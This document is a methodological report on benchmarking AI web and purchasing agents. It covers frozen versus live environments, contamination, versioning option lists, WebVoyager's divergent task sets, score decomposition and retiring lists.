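Developers can test whether an agent relies on memory by removing the pages that support an answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes an experiment that removed every document in the BrowseComp-Plus collection identified as supporting an answer. An agent that still answers correctly must be remembering or guessing. A developer could likewise remove Opus 5 from a frozen shop and see whether the agent still recommends it.

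These gains depend on the list closely matching the frozen copy. Whoever maintains the list should compile it from the frozen pages, because some sellers block the software that copies websites, and a list compiled from the live web could include a supplier that the agent has no way to find. Chen and colleagues had to drop 137 questions because they couldn't download all the supporting pages.

All the pages should also come from the same date. RetroSearch can combine pages stored at different times within a set period, which does little harm when an agent is looking for a historical statistic. But in a purchasing test, the agent might compare one supplier's August price with another's October price.

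### What a frozen environment leaves out

The main drawback of freezing the environment is that the agent can't discover anything the developer didn't store. A copy made on 31 August can't be used to test whether an agent would notice the release of Opus 5.5. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that their stored pages may also prevent agents from finding new ways to solve a task, because an agent that looks somewhere unexpected finds nothing.

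A developer can recover part of this test by freezing the environment on two dates. A good agent should choose Opus 5 in the August copy and Opus 5.5 in the copy from 5 October. An agent that answers from memory will probably choose the same model in both. But this method covers only the new options that the developer found in time to store.

A task can also become easier when the copy lacks pages that might mislead an agent. Bosse and colleagues point out that predicting all of these pages is harder than predicting which pages lead to the right answer. A much larger collection helps. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on a version of BrowseComp-Plus that uses 553 million documents from a collection built independently of the benchmark. That version keeps a question only if the collection supports every step towards its answer, so it still drops questions with poorly documented answers.

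RetroSearch isn't completely frozen, because Google's current rankings determine which stored pages an agent sees and in what order. Bosse and colleagues expect the effect to be small, but it could grow as the web changes, since Google may stop returning some of the stored pages.

A model trained after the freeze may know about products that the frozen environment lacks. If a developer tests a newer model in the August copy, it might recommend Opus 5.5 from memory and score zero, although the recommendation would be sound outside the test. Stating the date in the task makes this less likely. Letting the agent place a simulated order also helps, because an agent that finds the product unavailable can choose again, as it could in a real shop.

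An agent can also score unfairly well if it knows what happened after its environment was frozen. FutureSearch runs a forecasting test, BTF-3, in which agents use a frozen copy of the web to predict events that have already happened. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, notes that this lets forecasts be scored immediately. But Claude Opus 5's training data ran until May 2026, and the questions date from late April and May, so the model may already have seen some of the outcomes.

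FutureSearch looked for signs that Opus 5 had learned the outcomes in training. The model answered none of five questions about events in May correctly, and its lead over other models was no larger on questions close to the end of its training. FutureSearch found no leaked outcomes, but couldn't rule out that more recent background knowledge had helped the model search. A newer purchasing agent could have the same advantage in an old shop, because its training might have covered which suppliers are worth looking up.

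Bosse and colleagues expect to make new copies periodically because of this problem, so a frozen benchmark still needs maintenance. They also couldn't connect commercial research products to RetroSearch, so they had to test those on the live web. A company that buys a finished purchasing agent may therefore be unable to use a frozen test.

### Which method suits which purpose

Freezing works best for controlled comparisons. If a developer changes an agent's instructions and its score rises by three points, the developer needs to know that changes in the market didn't cause the rise. Consistent scores also matter in training, where an agent may make thousands of attempts. A frozen shop makes those attempts cheap to run and gives the same choice the same reward each time. However, the agent may memorise the shop's best products during training, so the developer should vary the tasks and replace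 the frozen copy from time to time.

A query run on the decision date is better for judging an agent in actual use, because the company wants to know whether its agent chose well from the products on the market that day, including any that were unknown a month earlier. In the running example, an agent that had learned to choose Opus 5 would score perfectly in the August copy but cost the company an extra $400 a month in October. Even a carefully built test frozen in August could not reveal that loss.

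When an agent does well in a frozen test but badly on the live market, the developer should first check whether the frozen copy is an easier test, with fewer products or fewer misleading pages. If it isn't, and the agent chooses the best option whenever it sees it, the fault probably lies in the agent's search.

A live test can also supply material for later frozen tests. If the software saves the query's result and every page the agent opened, the developer can reuse the decision after prices have changed. Another agent may look for suppliers whose pages the first one never opened, so the developer should also save the pages for every option the query returned.

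## Versioning lists and comparing scores across versions

Saved copies of a list are useful only if people can tell which copy produced a score. An agent that chose Claude Opus 5.5 on 5 October scores 0 on the list of 31 August and 1 on a corrected list, and both scores are accurate for the list used. Nobody seems to have studied how different versions of an option list affect scores, so the evidence here comes from benchmarks for web agents, financial search and questions about the news.

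### What a version should record

A bitemporal table lets keepers rebuild the list for any date. A version is one such list, named and saved as a snapshot (a dated copy that nobody edits afterwards). The table shows what the keepers in the running example might have saved on 12 October, when they added Opus 5.5.

| Part of the record | Contents for version 2 |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | The complete file, with four options |
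| Entry identifiers | Option 4 is Claude Opus 5.5 |
| List date | 12 October 2026, when the keepers last checked every entry |
| Sources | Saved copies of Anthropic's announcement and price page |
| Change log | "Added option 4. On sale since 22 September, but we missed the release." |
| Grader's configuration | The scoring formula, the token volumes, the quality floor, and the name and settings of any language model that acts as judge |

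Every published score should name the list version it was graded against, for example "0.8 on contract-review list 2". If the maintainers correct a price or change the formula, they should publish version 3 and leave version 2 as it was.

An entry's identifier should stay the same when its price or name changes. Otherwise, a program comparing two versions would treat Cursor's renaming to Grok Build as one product being withdrawn and another released. In LiveSearch, Wang and colleagues compute each question's identifier from the parts that never change, such as the company and the figure requested, and leave out the dates. Few facts about a product are certain to stay fixed, so the maintainers of an option list would do better to give each entry an arbitrary number and never reuse it.

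*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts much of this information into a single signature. Its software writes about 2,000 questions from the past day's news whenever someone runs it. Two people who run it will get different questions because the news changes and a language model's output varies. Each set's signature therefore lists the model that wrote the questions, its settings, the date and time, and a random identifier. Li and colleagues ask anyone who reports a score to cite the full signature and share the questions.

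A random identifier stays the same when someone edits the file, so keepers can also record a hash, a short code that a program computes from the file's contents. If anyone changes even one price, the file's hash will no longer match the recorded one.

In the maintenance policy for KNOWS, the benchmark of research tasks that end in a document or spreadsheet, Gill and colleagues promise to log every change to a task or its grading program as a new version. They will also archive each earlier version so that people can still interpret and reproduce the results reported on it.

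### How WebVoyager's versions drifted apart

WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon and Google Flights, shows what can happen without such a policy. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's creators have not actively maintained it, and that each team using it therefore decided for itself which tasks to drop or rewrite.

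The table shows four of the results that Akkil and colleagues collected. The last column, calculated from these results, gives the lowest and highest scores the agent could have had on all 643 tasks, depending on how many of the dropped tasks it would have completed.

| Agent | Tasks kept | Reported success | Possible success on all 643 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 588 | 89% | 81–90% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 85.8% | 85–86% |
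| Convergence | 640 | 82% | 82% |
| Agent-E, with automatic checking | 643 | 81.2% | 81% |

Browser Use has a clear lead in the reported figures, but its range of possible scores on the full set includes Skyvern's. Google and OpenAI also left out tasks when they tested Project Mariner and Operator, but did not say how many, so nobody can calculate a range for either agent.

These ranges do not account for differences in the remaining tasks, which some teams edited. One original task was to find a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe. Skyvern's developers lowered the requirement to at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to meet. More than 75 tasks also contained fixed dates that had passed or soon would. Agent-E's developers moved the dates forward by eight months, and many other teams did not explain how they handled them. The choice of date affects difficulty because an agent may have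 to click through a booking calendar month by month. Akkil and colleagues now set such dates relative to the day of the test, for example 20 days ahead.

A change log would also record why each task was dropped. Browser Use's developers called their 55 excluded tasks "impossible", but Akkil and colleagues found that many were merely difficult. In *RMSWeb*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started from Browser Use's selection and also excluded 55 tasks, which they describe as outdated. If these are the same 55, some were probably hard rather than outdated. Liu and colleagues do state the number of tasks beside each result, so readers can see that the paper's own scores come from 588 tasks and many of the others from 595.

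Removing tasks from a benchmark can raise an agent's score even when the agent has not improved. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (October 2026) report in *Back to Basics* that one of their agents scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% on a subset of 536. The agent completed 371 of the tasks they kept but only 17 of the 107 they removed.

Only some of the 107 tasks were removed because of age. Sixteen had outdated wording. Other teams had already treated 48 as impossible, for reasons that may or may not include age. The other 43 were on the Cambridge Dictionary website, which blocked the researchers' browser on nearly every visit, although Liu and colleagues ran those tasks by changing how their own browser identified itself.

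Removing tasks doesn't always raise a score by much. When Pham-Dinh and colleagues dropped 20 blocked tasks from another benchmark of 300, the same agent's score rose only from 25.7% to 26.1%, because it had done almost as well on the dropped tasks as on the others. The effect depends on how much harder the removed tasks are than the rest, so knowing how many were removed isn't enough to correct for it.

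The grader had also changed. WebVoyager's official grading script uses a model that OpenAI has since retired. Pham-Dinh's team and Liu's team both used GPT-4o as the judge, but one showed it the last 15 screenshots of each attempt and the other the last four. Akkil and colleagues cite a finding that automatic graders for WebVoyager disagree with human graders on 20–40% of tasks. Changing the judge could therefore shift a score as much as changing the tasks.

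The best-known figure in Akkil and colleagues' paper is a success rate of 68.6% for Operator, against the 87% that OpenAI had reported. The 18-point gap does not measure how far WebVoyager had gone out of date, because Akkil and colleagues had replaced easy tasks with harder ones, required the agent to use a named website and had people grade the results. They also work at Emergence AI, which built Agent-E, a competing agent.

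One recommendation is to formally remove a task from the benchmark when it becomes unachievable and update all earlier scores. Updating the scores takes only simple arithmetic if every team has published its result on each task. If someone rewrites a task, earlier agents have to attempt the new version.

### Separating the list's effect from the agent's

Suppose a company scored an agent in August, then bought a new agent and scored it in October on an updated list. The new agent's score is 2 points lower. To find out why, the company also runs the old agent on the new list.

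| Agent | Old list | New list |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 72% | 64% |
| New agent | Not tested | 70% |

The change in score then splits into two parts:

new agent on new list − old agent on old list = [old agent on new list − old agent on old list] + [new agent on new list − old agent on new list]

−2 = (64 − 72) + (70 − 64) = −8 + 6

The old agent scored 8 points lower on the updated test, and the new agent is 6 points better than the old one on the current market. Without the extra run, the company would have concluded that it had bought a slightly worse agent.

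The 8 points reflect everything that changed except the agent, which could include a more complicated market, a website that started blocking agents, or a switch to a stricter judge. The company can measure the effect of changing judges separately by having the old and new judges score the same attempts.

The missing figure in the table, the new agent's score on the old list, could change the split. If it were 75%, the new agent would be only 3 points ahead of the old agent on that list, and would score 5 points lower on the new list. Its lead would then be larger on the new list, which would suggest that it copes better with whatever changed. The company can measure the missing score only if it kept a frozen copy of the August environment.

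### Why the old agent has to run again

Rescoring the old agent's saved choices against the new list would give the wrong answer, though it would cost less than running the agent again. In the running example, an agent that chose Claude Opus 5 on 1 September made the best choice then available. That choice scores 0.8 against the October list because Opus 5.5 is cheaper. If the same agent ran again in October, it might find Opus 5.5 and score 1.

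Saved choices cannot include options that came out later, so rescoring them makes the old agent look worse than it is. If the rescored choices in the company's test got 55% instead of 64%, the new agent would appear to be better by 15 points instead of 6.

Both agents should also run at about the same time. Liu and colleagues evaluated all their models within one time window because scores on live websites can drift as the sites change. For an option list, a price could rise between two runs that are a few days apart.

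The company should check that the old agent hasn't changed. An agent built on one of the Gemini 2.5 models that Google reroutes to newer ones would keep its name and settings but run on a different model, which would invalidate the comparison. The company should save the model's exact version along with the agent's instructions and tools, and prefer models whose providers let customers fix the version.

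### When the old agent no longer exists

Sometimes a rerun is impossible, for example when the agent depended on a model that its provider has withdrawn, such as OpenAI's o4-mini.

One substitute is to compare the agents only on decisions whose options and correct answers are the same in both versions. Suppose 60 of 100 decisions did not change. If the old agent got 45 of them right in August and the new one got 48 right in October, their scores are 75% and 80%. Stable identifiers make these decisions easy to find. But the unchanged decisions come from the slowest-moving markets, so the comparison doesn't measure how well an agent notices new options, which may be the main reason for buying a new agent.

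The other substitute keeps all the decisions and grades each run against the options available on its own decision date. Wang and colleagues do this when they follow a model over time. The method is fair to each agent, but it does not show whether the decisions became harder, as they would if a market grew from three similar suppliers to 20. If a third agent is available on both dates, running it each time gives a rough idea of how much the difficulty changed.

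When neither method works well, the company should report two separate scores with their versions and not subtract one from the other.

### What an average hides

Even a correct comparison of averages can miss most of what changed. Wang and colleagues tested three models on the same 85 financial questions on 14 and 16 September 2026 and graded each run against the answers for that date.

| Model | Right on 14 September | Right on 16 September | Became wrong | Became right |
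|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 57 | 11 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 57 | 11 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 57 | 12 | 10 |

DeepSeek's average score stayed at 67%, but the verdict changed on 22 questions, more than a quarter of the total. The model answered only 46 questions correctly on both dates. A company that relied on it for one kind of question could have seen it get much better or worse at them.

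Changes in the correct answers don't explain all of this. The correct answer differed between the two dates for 56 questions, and DeepSeek gained 11 of those and lost five. On the other 29 questions, where the correct answer stayed the same, DeepSeek lost six and gained none. Kimi lost three of the 29 and GLM lost five, also with no gains.

Ordinary variation between runs would normally produce some gains as well as losses. Fourteen losses and no gains suggest that something else became harder, although the models may have failed on the same few questions, which would make the pattern less surprising. Wang and colleagues do not identify a cause. The agents' tool for opening web pages had been unavailable on 15 September, so a lingering fault is possible. Whatever the cause, keeping the same answers did not guarantee that the test stayed the same, and a comparison limited to shared, unchanged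 decisions has the same weakness.

Counting gains and losses also helps show whether an improvement is real. Pham-Dinh and colleagues compare agents on live websites with McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks where one agent succeeds and the other fails. If the agents are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that succeeds on any of these tasks.

The 6-point improvement in the company's 100-decision test could come from 14 decisions that only the new agent got right and eight that only the old agent got right. If two equally good agents differed on 22 decisions, the split would be at least that uneven about 29% of the time. It would have to reach 17 to five before that probability fell below 5%. The company should therefore test more decisions, or run both agents several times, before it concludes that the new agent is better. Liu and colleagues ran every task three times.

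### When to retire a list

Keepers can retire a single decision without retiring the whole list. When a LiveSearch question has no answer on a given day, Wang and colleagues keep it in the pool because the data may return, but they consider retiring it if this happens repeatedly. Keepers could similarly keep a purchasing decision when a supplier's website is down for a day, but retire it if the company has stopped buying the product, because the decision no longer tests anything useful.

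A decision may also stop separating good agents from bad ones. In a pilot with 11 models, Wang and colleagues found that every model solved 41 of 86 questions and no model solved ten, so only 35 separated the models. For their main question set, they dropped the types that every model in an earlier run had solved. Keepers should be slower to drop a decision that every agent passes if the company depends on getting it right, since a future agent could still fail it. If every agent fails a decision, they should check the list behind it before calling the decision hard.

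People should stop using the whole list to produce new scores when its possible errors are larger than the differences they want to measure. If two agents are 3 points apart and the keepers cannot establish the correct options for 10% of the decisions, those decisions could easily reverse the agents' order. The keepers can repair the list or remove those decisions in a new version, but if they don't have the time or money for either, the list is no longer fit for ranking agents.

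A list that no one maintains should also be retired, even if most of its entries are still correct. WebVoyager remained popular after its creators stopped maintaining it, and users then produced versions whose scores nobody could compare. If its creators had announced a final version and an end date, users would have known which set of tasks the published scores referred to.

When a list is retired, its keepers should archive the last version with its sources and change log, give the reason for retiring it, and name a replacement if there is one. Before they close the old test, they should run several agents on both the old list and its replacement in the same week. Those paired scores let people judge how the two lists differ, and nobody can collect them once the old websites, prices and models are gone.
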